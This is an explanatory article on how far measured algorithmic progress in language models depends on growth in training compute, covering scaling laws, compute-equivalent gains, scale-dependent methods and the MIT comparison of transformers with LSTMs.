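# How far algorithmic progress in AI depends on compute, and what the compute race adds to it

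## Compute, algorithms and the claim that they are linked

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved over the past fifteen years for two technical reasons, which researchers usually count separately. Developers have used more and more computation, or "compute", to train their models, and they have found methods that produce a better model with the same compute, known as algorithmic progress. Forecasters commonly multiply the growth rates of the two and project the result forward. Proposals to cap the size of training runs would limit compute but leave developers free to improve their methods.

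Compute and algorithms may not be entirely separate sources of AI progress. Several researchers argue that the largest algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs, and that finding new ones takes compute. If so, a race among developers to buy chips would also raise the measured rate of algorithmic progress.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them through arithmetic on decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Training compute of frontier AI models* that OpenAI used 3×10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023, almost 70 times as much. Developers increase training compute by using more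 chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. They also use compute for trial runs that never become products, and this experiment compute is not included in the released model's training compute.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or solutions that a program can check.

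Loss is the standard measure of error in pretraining, and lower is better. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.1. No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss remains however much it is trained, and this is called the irreducible loss.

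A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as training grows. In its simplest form, with C for training compute,

L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−α)

where L₀ is the irreducible loss and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. Subtract L₀ and take logarithms of both sides, and the curve becomes a straight line:

log(L − L₀) = log a − α · log C

On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, the line falls with slope α. If α is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, which is a 21 per cent reduction. Each further 21 per cent reduction takes another tenfold increase in compute. Researchers count compute in multiples because equal percentage reductions in this loss take equal multiples of compute.

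Loss is a poor measure of progress in post-training, which aims to change how the model uses its ability to predict text. Researchers use benchmark scores for post-training instead, and developers publish few figures on how much compute it uses. Most numerical claims about algorithmic progress are therefore based mainly on pretraining.

### Turning better methods into compute

Researchers usually measure how much better a new method is by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the older method needs to match it. In an example from *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, a model built with method A takes three times as much compute as one built with method A′ to reach the same pretraining loss, so A′ has a gain of 3 over A.

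The scaling law shows how a modest improvement in loss becomes a large multiple of compute. Suppose a new method lowers the constant a by 10 per cent and leaves α at 0.1. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

gain = (a_old / a_new)^(1/α) = (1/0.9)^10 ≈ 2.9

So a 10 per cent cut in reducible loss is equivalent to using nearly three times the compute. This multiplier does not depend on C, so a single number describes the gain for a run of any size. On the logarithmic plot, the two methods are parallel lines a constant horizontal distance apart. If the new method had changed α instead, that distance would grow or shrink with C, and any single number would be right for only one size of run.

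Even when the lines are parallel, someone has to choose the performance level at which to compare algorithms. In a 2020 study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, had fallen by a factor of 44. Epoch AI objects that such a figure depends on the target chosen. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes newer algorithms look unimportant, while a hard target makes the algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress.

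Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. It equals the compute that the reference method would have needed to do as well. Anson Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes a better method as effectively a larger compute budget. He prefers the term "software progress", since better training data also reduce the compute a model needs. He also points out that the concept breaks down with distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model then needs far less compute than it otherwise would, but distillation cannot take it past the large model's abilities, so multiplying a frontier budget by that gain would predict performance that nobody can reach.

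### What forecasters multiply

In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of the growth in training compute; its more recent dashboard, *Trends in AI*, gives 5x for frontier language models since 2020. For algorithms the most common figure is about 3x a year, from Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight to nine months. Take 4x and 3x, and start from a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP:

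| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the year-0 method | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×10²⁵ | 1 | 1×10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4×10²⁵ | 3 | 1.2×10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.6×10²⁶ | 9 | 1.44×10²⁷ |

Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, 4-fold from compute and 3-fold from algorithms, and so 144-fold in two years. Published forecasts use similar figures. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put the recent rise at about 10x a year. Forecasters also divide the growth between compute and algorithms by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Log 4 is 56 per cent of log 12, so compute gets 56 per cent and algorithms 44. The forecasting note *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* does this with 4.5x for compute and 6.3x for software, which gives software 55 per cent.

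*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this practice to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might match human abilities, which converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in training compute. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE later took the same approach, multiplying training compute by software efficiency.

This arithmetic rests on several assumptions. The first is that the gain is the same for every size of run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capabilities to the logarithm of its training compute by a straight line, and explicitly assumes that progress shifts the line without changing its slope. The second is that a tenfold larger run and a tenfold better method are interchangeable, because only their product matters. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and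 Becker make this assumption by modelling the length of task an AI system can complete as a function of effective compute alone. The third is that all laboratories have equally good methods at any moment. Ho says one of his own earlier models implied this by making software quality a function of the date, and he calls it clearly false.

The two factors can also overlap. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips and drops to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, then recovers to 60 through clever engineering. The engineers may well record a 1.5x algorithmic improvement, but the company simply has more chips running at the old efficiency. Multiplying its growth in compute by that 1.5x counts the same gain twice.

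The most important assumption in forecasts is that each rate would continue if the other changed. If compute growth slows from 4x a year to 2x and the trends are independent, algorithms keep improving 3x a year and effective compute grows 6x a year. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute, its rate falls to the square root of 3, about 1.7x, and effective compute grows only 3.5x a year. After two years, the first forecast is three times the second. The gap is larger if compute stops growing, because effective compute still grows 3x a year in the first forecast but doesn't grow at all in the second.

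### The argument for a link

The claim that the trends depend on each other has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The largest algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run.
2. Finding and testing new methods takes compute.
3. Racing against rivals raises developers' spending on compute.

Therefore, part of measured algorithmic progress is a result of the race, and compute and algorithms are not independent inputs to a forecast.

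The second half of the conclusion is easier to reach than the first. Because compute has been growing, either premise 1 or premise 2 is enough to link the trends. Holding the race responsible also requires premise 3, in the sense that developers bought more compute than they would have without rivals. If they would have bought the same chips anyway because bigger models earn more, algorithmic progress still depends on compute, but competition has little to do with it.

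Premises 1 and 2 also support the conclusion in different ways. Premise 1 supports it even if nobody has a new idea. Byrnes illustrates this with the transformer, the 2017 network design used in today's language models, and the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switch in 2018 and then only build larger transformers until 2025, algorithmic efficiency measured against the LSTM rises another tenfold, although nobody has improved an algorithm. That is why the conclusion includes the word "measured". Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) suggest more generally, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that the growth of compute, rather than the passage of time, may drive most of the measured trend.

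Under premise 2, the new methods are real, and compute determines how soon developers discover them. These gains can outlast the conditions that produced them, because a small laboratory can use a method that works at any size as soon as its staff read about it. If compute stopped growing, gains like the transformer's would stop increasing at once, but discovery would continue because developers could still run experiments on their existing chips. It would slow down if good ideas get harder to find.

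Some forecasting models, including Davidson's and GATE, already contain premise 2 because they treat experiment compute as an input to research. Ho knows of none that treats the growth of training runs as itself a source of software progress, which premise 1 requires.

### Four ways the trends can be tied

Two lines that rise together on a chart are compatible with several causal stories, and only some of them support the argument.

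An algorithmic gain may be realised only at scale (premise 1). A researcher could write the idea on a whiteboard, but it does little for a small model and a great deal for a large one. Forethought illustrates this with a method worth 2x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000x at 10²⁵. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) calls such advances compute-dependent, and those that help at any size compute-independent. Publishing a compute-dependent method does little for anyone without a large cluster, and a cap on the size of training runs would also cap the gain from it.

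Premise 2 is that a gain may instead be discoverable only with compute. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and larger ones, which matter because a method that works in a small test may fail in a big one. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team makes a strong version of this claim, that the most important advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Whitfill and colleagues go further to keep their model simple, treating experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, an assumption they describe as contestable. Discovery can also depend on premise 1 because, as Forethought observes, if a method's advantage grows with scale, a larger experiment makes that advantage easier to see against a well-tuned rival, and researchers need less judgement to pick it out.

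Investment can raise both compute and algorithmic progress without either one causing the other. The same money pays for chips and researchers, and the researchers may find improvements that needed hardly any of the chips. Epoch AI notes in its summary of the 2024 estimate that compute and algorithms rose together historically, which makes their contributions hard to separate, and that future progress in both depends on investment. This possibility bears on premise 3, because a race for funding could still speed up algorithmic progress by paying for researchers' salaries. But if investment explains both trends, the chart is no evidence for premises 1 and 2, and a limit on compute that left research budgets alone would slow algorithmic progress much less than the argument implies.

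Finally, causation can also run from better algorithms to more compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* disputes the conclusion, which many commentators drew when the Chinese developer DeepSeek produced strong models on a comparatively small budget, that efficient methods would reduce demand for chips. It argues that a better method raises the performance a developer can expect from a very large run, which makes the run a better investment. A better method also makes AI services cheaper, and where those services can replace other inputs such as human labour, customers may buy so much more that total spending rises. The essay acknowledges that this effect could end once the market is saturated, as it did for ordinary computers after 2000. Causation in this direction would make the trends dependent even if premises 1 and 2 were false. It also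 complicates premise 3, because some of the spending that looks like a response to rivals may be a firm's response to its own better methods.

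## What makes an algorithmic gain depend on scale

If no new ideas are introduced, growth in compute can raise measured algorithmic progress only if a method's advantage over its predecessor widens as training runs get larger. Whether it widens depends on how quickly each method's loss falls as compute grows.

### The gain as a function of compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements that developers add after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. The gain is C′/C, where C is the improved model's training compute and C′ is the training compute a model without the improvement would need to match its performance.

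Earlier researchers calculated each gain at only one size of training run, the one used in the paper that introduced the technique, and left open how the gain would change with more training compute. They had reason to expect some change, because prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps bigger models more. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function, g(C), whose value can vary with the size of the run.

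The function is only meaningful if researchers tune both methods carefully at every size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) made training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast by adjusting only the learning rate in a recipe that many papers use as a baseline. A researcher who compared a new method that added nothing with the untuned recipe could therefore report a 2x gain. The old method must also be able to reach the new one's performance. If its loss levels off above the new method's, no amount of compute will let it match the new method, and the gain is undefined at that point.

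### Parallel, steeper and bending curves

If an old and a new method have parallel lines on a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, the new method saves the same fraction of compute in a student's experiment as in a frontier run. This seems to be true of some improvements to optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that even Adam, the basis of the usual optimizer for language models, mainly improved the constant in the scaling law and left the exponent unchanged.

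If the new method's line is steeper, the gain grows with every increase in compute. Ferbach and colleagues looked for an optimizer with a steeper line, starting from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a small sample of data, and momentum, which carries over part of the earlier adjustments. In a simplified mathematical model of learning, they proved that momentum with fixed settings has the same exponent, and so the same slope, as SGD. When they made the settings depend on the size of the model or the length of training, the exponent improved for a broad range of data. LSTMs trained on text this way also had a steeper line than those trained with SGD. The work shows that an optimizer can change the slope, but not that any does so for today's transformers, because the proof covers only the simplified model and the text experiments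 used LSTMs.

A gain can also grow with scale because the old method contained a mistake that does more harm at larger scales. Developers need a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text, and the influential Kaplan rule of 2020 gave large models too little text. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 corrected this. The two rules perform almost equally well in the range of compute from which the Kaplan rule was derived, but the Kaplan rule falls further behind as compute grows beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues' formula puts the gain from the correction at about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7x at 1.3×10²² FLOP.

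A mistake of this kind is hard to see in the small runs that researchers can afford to repeat. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives two probable reasons why the correction took until 2022. The error may not have mattered much until training runs became huge, and researchers found it fairly soon after that. Finding it was also very expensive, because it meant training many models with different settings.

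Hardware can produce a similar pattern. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that reduces the memory it needs. The change did little for small models, but memory became a constraint as models grew, and developers adopted it in large models such as Google's PaLM. There is no single model size at which such a method becomes valuable. For this reason, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats low and high compute as a continuum, although it sorts methods into two classes.

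### Gains that shrink or reverse

Some methods become less useful as runs grow. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW, the usual version of Adam, with newer optimizers that treat blocks of parameters as matrices instead of updating each parameter separately. After careful tuning, the best of the newer optimizers gave a gain of up to 1.4x on models of about 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1x at 1.2 billion. The models differ in size by only about a factor of ten, which is too little to tell whether the gain would settle slightly above 1x or disappear in larger models. The ranking of the new optimizers also changed with the amount of text per parameter, so total compute alone didn't determine the gain.

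The gain from data filtering can turn into a loss as compute grows. Developers usually discard most of the raw web text they collect and train on the rest. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest version kept 2.1 per cent of the text. They then trained models of different sizes for increasing lengths of time on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text when it ran out. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on it than on any filtered version, but a model with 15 million parameters did worse on it than on most of the filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing.

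A small training run can use only part of the available text, so it does better with the best documents. A large run on heavily filtered text has to repeat the same documents many times, and the model learns more from mediocre text it has not seen. Whether filtering helps therefore depends on the amount of text as well as on compute. For the 240-trillion-token archive they drew on, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text could outperform text selected by a standard filter from about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 50,000 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. A gain measured in small runs can therefore be a loss in large enough ones, though this result gives no reason to stop filtering at that scale.

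Developers can also deliberately flatten the curve of loss against compute by filtering out training text on a subject they do not want a model to learn. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), loss on the filtered subject falls as a smaller power of compute than in ordinary training. The paper measures the effect as a compute-equivalent gain below 1, which is the fraction of the filtered model's compute that an ordinary model needs to do equally badly on that subject. This fraction shrinks as the training run grows because the filtered curve is flatter.

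### Deriving a gain that grows

The steeper case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let the reducible loss be A·C^(−a) for the old method and B·C^(−b) for the new one, where b is larger than a. Suppose that the new method spends C, and that the old method needs C′ to match it:

A · C′^(−a) = B · C^(−b)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a)

and dividing by C gives the gain:

g(C) = C′/C = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

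If a and b are equal, the power of C disappears and the gain is constant. If b is larger, the gain grows as a power of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to training runs of LSTMs and of a transformer built with early-style components. For the LSTM they found A = 39.7 and a = 0.067, and for the transformer B = 74.9 and b = 0.089. The exponent b/a − 1 is then 0.328, and the formula becomes

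g(C) ≈ 7.7×10⁻⁵ · C^0.328

Each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the gain.

| C (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer that spends C | Gain if the transformer spends C | Gain if the LSTM spends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4×10¹⁷ | 14x | 7x |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2×10¹⁹ | 62x | 22x |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8×10²² | 280x | 70x |
| 1.3×10²² | 1.8×10²⁵ | 1,400x | 230x |

The last two columns differ because one fixes the old method's compute and the other fixes the new method's. A transformer can match an LSTM that uses 10¹⁸ FLOP with about 4.5×10¹⁶ FLOP, and at that smaller size its advantage is only 22x. The two conventions would agree if the gain were constant, but because it grows with compute, anyone who quotes a figure has to say which method uses C. Gundlach and colleagues define the function by the old method's compute, but their published figure of about 1,300x at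 1.3×10²² FLOP fits only the convention in which the new method uses C. Davidson and colleagues also used that convention, and all the gains below follow it. Rounding in the published constants can account for the difference between 1,300x and 1,400x.

The larger values are much less certain than the smaller ones. The training runs behind the fits used around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the last row extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The formula also raises A/B to roughly the fifteenth power, so a 1 per cent error in that ratio becomes a 16 per cent error in the gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the curves fitted to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Their estimate of the total gain in 2023, 3,360x including other improvements, then ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The gain grows with scale throughout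 that range, but its size at the frontier is uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction.

Under this formula, the gain grows with compute even if neither the LSTM nor the transformer changes. Gundlach and colleagues take the training compute of notable models to grow 4.1x a year, so the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.328, or about 1.6, each year. Over six years this comes to a factor of 16.

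Two straight lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. These two cross at about 3×10¹² FLOP, far below any useful training run, so the transformer is better at every size that matters. The results for filtered and unfiltered text also cross, but at a much larger scale. Whether people regard a method as an improvement therefore depends partly on the size of the training runs they can do.

### Progress against which reference

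An algorithmic gain compares two methods, and when it depends on scale, the choice of the older method can determine the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. All of them use mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The algorithmic efficiency of these models grows about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against dense transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network.

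The calculation assumes that mixture of experts is worth a constant 2x over a dense transformer, so the growth rate of that gain is zero. The gain over LSTMs rises with compute every year, even though the models themselves don't change. The fitted exponents above give a growth rate of 59 per cent a year, and rounding is enough to explain the difference from 63 per cent.

Gains that depend on scale do not simply multiply either. A mixture-of-experts model that uses compute C does as well as a dense transformer that uses 2C, so its advantage over an LSTM is 2 · g(2C). With the values above, this is 2.5 times g(C), although mixture of experts alone gives only a 2x gain. The extra factor of 1.25 arises because the mixture-of-experts model matches a larger transformer, and larger transformers are further ahead of the LSTM.

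*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the introduction of the transformer was worth almost two years of algorithmic progress. This treats the transformer as a single gain of fixed size. If the gain grows with compute, its size depends on the performance level used to measure it, and the transformer keeps adding to measured progress long after its introduction.

The right reference algorithm depends on the question. A historian who wants to know how much compute the methods of 2012 would need to match a current model should measure against LSTMs. A laboratory that wants to know how much a year of research has improved its models at a given budget should measure against its own previous method, and in this example the research has added nothing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even if forecasters were certain that progress measured against a fixed old algorithm would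 stay exponential, this would not guarantee any progress over current models.

### A transformer discovered ten years late

Forethought points out that a scale-dependent method can have more impact if researchers find it later. A method that gives a 3x gain today might give 100x in a few years, whereas a scale-invariant method would still give 3x. Given the exponents for LSTMs and transformers, going from 3x to 100x takes about 43,000 times as much compute, or between seven and eight years of growth at 4.1x a year.

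Suppose researchers in one world discover the transformer in year 0 and researchers in another discover it in year 10. In both worlds, the largest training run uses 10¹⁸ FLOP in year 0, compute grows 4.1x a year, and researchers make no other algorithmic discoveries.

| Year | Compute of the largest run (FLOP) | Gain over LSTMs, early discovery | Gain over LSTMs, late discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
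| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 62x | 1x |
| 5 | 1.2×10²¹ | 630x | 1x |
| 9 | 3.3×10²³ | 4,000x | 1x |
| 10 | 1.3×10²⁴ | 6,400x | 6,400x |

In the first world, an observer sees a 62x jump followed by ten years of steady progress at 1.6x a year, and may credit the steady progress to a continuing supply of ideas. In the second, the observer sees no progress for ten years and then a 6,400x jump. There was only one idea in each world, and both end with the same total gain, which averages 2.4x a year over the decade.

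The 6,400x gain cannot be divided between the transformer and compute growth, because part of it required both. Without compute growth, the transformer would have given a gain of 62x, which is a little under half of the total on a logarithmic scale, and compute growth would have produced no algorithmic gain without the transformer.

The weakest assumption in the experiment is that compute would grow equally fast in both worlds. The fitted curves imply that halving the reducible loss takes about 2,400 times the compute for a transformer and 31,000 times for an LSTM, so firms would have had much less reason to pay for enormous LSTMs. If compute grew only 2x a year until the transformer was discovered, the largest run in year 10 would use about 10²¹ FLOP, and the gain from the transformer would be 610x on discovery. Developers would then have a reason to buy many more chips, and the gain would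 rise as they did. The world that discovered the transformer late would probably be behind for some years afterward, because part of the compute growth in the early world was a response to the transformer.

Researchers also seem unlikely to overlook a transformer for so long. Forethought argues that even a very badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM at 2026 scale, because it might be 100x better when a good one would be 1,000x better. In the example, a transformer that wastes nine-tenths of its compute performs like a good one with a tenth of the compute, so its gain over an LSTM is 2.9x in year 0 and about 300x in year 10. But researchers would see the larger gain only in a large run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same transformer's gain is about 0.65x in any year, so it would do worse than the LSTM.

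## Transformers against recurrent networks

The fitted exponents for LSTMs and transformers come from a single set of experiments, which is also the most direct evidence that a large algorithmic gain has grown with compute. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the work in November 2025 and have revised it since. They began by noting that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the improvements they could test or look up came to less than 100x at small scale. A gain that widens as training runs grow could account for much of the difference.

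### How the two networks read text

An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, reads text one token at a time and carries a list of numbers of fixed length, called its state, from each token to the next. At every step, trained filters called gates set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new token to write in:

new state = (forget gate × old state) + (input gate × new information)

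A recurrent network has to fit everything it retains about the earlier text into its state. Information from a word fifty tokens back has to survive fifty updates to that state.

A transformer keeps a separate record of every token and looks back at all of them through an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes a query and compares it with a key for every token so far. The comparison gives a set of weights that add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the tokens' values, which hold the information to pass on:

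output for token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · valueⱼ

Attention reaches a word fifty tokens back in one step. A transformer stacks many layers, each with attention followed by a small feedforward network.

Attention might benefit more from size because a larger transformer has more memory for every token it has read. The largest LSTM in the MIT experiments carries 768 numbers from one token to the next, however long the text. The largest transformer stores a key and a value of 256 numbers each for every token in each of its 16 layers, which comes to about a million numbers after 128 tokens. Transformers also process all the tokens of a training passage at once. This saves time on modern chips but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so a gain measured in FLOP doesn't include it. This explanation of the advantage is plausible, but the MIT team measured the size of the difference and did not test its cause.

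### The experiments

The team compared a modern transformer, an early-style transformer and an LSTM. The modern transformer uses components that are standard today. The early-style transformer uses older versions of four of them: the activation function (a nonlinear step inside each layer), the normalisation that keeps the numbers in a workable range, the method of marking each token's position, and the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment). The LSTM has one layer and mostly follows a recipe from 2017, by which time researchers had carefully tuned such networks.

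All three were trained on C4, a public corpus of web text, in passages of 128 tokens. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. For each design, the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, using 5 per cent of the full training budget per trial, then fitted a curve to the results and used it to set every model's learning rate. It then plotted loss against compute during training, kept only the points where no other run of the same design had a lower loss for the same compute, and fitted a power law to those from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

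Before fitting, the team subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from every result. Its own fits gave values close to 1.9 for all three designs, and other researchers have estimated 1.68 to 2.01 for web text. Refitting with values between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the results much less than changing the exponents did.

| Design | Constant | Exponent | R² | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
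| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 0.999 | 1,700x |
| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 0.998 | 2,400x |
| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 | 0.980 | 31,000x |

The fitted lines give the modern transformer a gain over the LSTM of 7.9x at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29x at a reducible loss of 2.5. Extending the lines to the compute of notable models in 2017 gives a gain of 77x, a little more than the 60x that *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes to the transformer.

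The 29x figure already depends on some extrapolation. The transformer reached a reducible loss of 2.5 within its measured range, but by the fitted line an LSTM needs about 8×10¹⁷ FLOP to reach it, about eight times the compute of the largest LSTM run. That run trained on 40 tokens per parameter and used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

### What the smaller changes add

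The team ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older or simpler one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Normalising the numbers before each operation instead of after it reduced compute by a factor of 1.87, and the optimizer AdamW reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain stochastic gradient descent. Rotary position encoding, a newer way of marking each token's position, gave a factor of 1.44 over the original method, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference.

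These gains do not multiply. Multiplying the gains from the four changes that separate the early-style transformer from the modern one would give 3.55x, but the measured difference was 1.33x. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying would give 21.7x, but the team measured 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T. Components from the same generation work well together, and removing one from a modern model makes it look more important than it was when researchers introduced it.

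Even the combined figures depend on how one reads the curves. The fitted power laws give 1.33x for the four changes and 7.9x for the whole step, so replacing the LSTM with an early-style transformer accounts for 5.9x at this scale. The individual training curves give 2.7x and 5.9x, so the replacement accounts for only about 2.2x.

The team treats the four component changes as scale-invariant because the two transformers' exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, are nearly the same. Under the gain formula, though, even this difference of 0.004 would roughly double the modern transformer's advantage as compute grows by seven orders of magnitude, from 10¹⁵ FLOP to the budgets of 2023. That doubling is small next to the growth of the gap with the LSTM.

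### Reconstructing the gain to 2023

To compare its results with the estimate of 22,000x, the team matched compute budgets to dates using the trend for notable models, whose compute grew 4.1x a year and reached 1.3×10²² FLOP in 2023. At that budget, the team's curves give a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM, or about 2.1x a year since 2012.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share of the total, on logarithms |
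|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early-style transformer, sized by the Kaplan rule | 352x | 72% |
| Correction from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16% |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The 3.7x is calculated from published scaling laws rather than new training runs. The 2.6x is roughly the measured 1.33x multiplied by 2x for mixture of experts, a value the team took from others' work.

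On a logarithmic scale, the first two gains together (1,309x) make up 88 per cent of the total, which is the source of the claim that two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of progress. The remaining 12 per cent still matters, because without that 2.6x gain the total would fall from 3,360x to about 1,300x. The logarithmic scale also makes the total look closer to the earlier estimate of 22,000x. On that scale 3,360x is 81 per cent of the estimate, though it is smaller by a factor of 6.5.

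Gundlach and colleagues have lowered their estimate of the total efficiency gain. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, quoted a gain of more than 20,000x at 10²³ FLOP from the first version of their paper, while the abstract they submitted to the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference gave 6,930x by 2023. The larger compute budget in Ho's figure accounts for only about a factor of two of the difference.

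At 10¹⁶ FLOP the same curves give only about 20x for the whole period. If the extrapolation is right, small and large developers using the same published methods would have seen very different progress.

### How far the lines can be trusted

The confidence intervals on the exponents are narrow, at 0.001 or less, but they are valid only if the line stays straight from the small runs to the 2023 budget.

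Gundlach and colleagues also tested a 25 per cent change in the exponent gap without requiring the altered line to pass through the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The line then pivots at 1 FLOP and misses the measured losses, and the total ranges from 17x to 2.16 million x, compared with 485x to 35,860x when the line must pass through the measured loss. The test with that requirement is fairer because only the extrapolation is in question.

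A 25 per cent change in the gap corresponds to only a small change in the LSTM's exponent, from 0.067 to about 0.061 or 0.074. Transformers' exponents differ by almost ten times as much from study to study. Work that used the same tokenizer as the MIT team found 0.092 to 0.106, while the Chinchilla researchers, using different text and another tokenizer, found 0.154. The MIT comparison avoids part of this problem by training all its models on the same text. But its agreement with earlier work supports only the transformer's line, and the team found very little research on how LSTMs scale.

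The 88 per cent share is more robust than the total, because the other improvements are so small that they would almost always make up a minority of the gain. Even if the total were 17x, the two scale-dependent changes would account for about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The share is more sensitive to the team's decision to leave out estimates for better data (up to 3x) and better tokenizers (1.68x), which it judged too uncertain. Including both at full value would raise the total to about 17,000x, close to the earlier estimate, and lower the scale-dependent share to 74 per cent.

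Ho accepts that scale dependence played an important part in measured progress but objects to relying on one paper. He calls the extrapolation "heroic" and adds that scale dependence may vary with scale, so a gap that widens between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP may not keep widening up to 10²³. He wants the experiment repeated with more compute, and with data and post-training included. He also notes that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than a steeper scaling curve does.

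In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader also objects that the MIT team did not test more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models, including new optimizers and forms of attention. One of the paper's authors replies that the paper covers only the period up to 2023. That answers the objection, but it also means that the 88 per cent figure describes the years in which the field changed its basic architecture, and is little evidence about the years since.

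### Whether the LSTM had a fair trial

Uneven tuning distorts the comparison more when the old method's curve is as flat as the LSTM's. If a better recipe lowered the LSTM's reducible loss by 10 per cent, the transformer's gain would fall almost fivefold, because 0.9^(1/0.067) is about 0.21.

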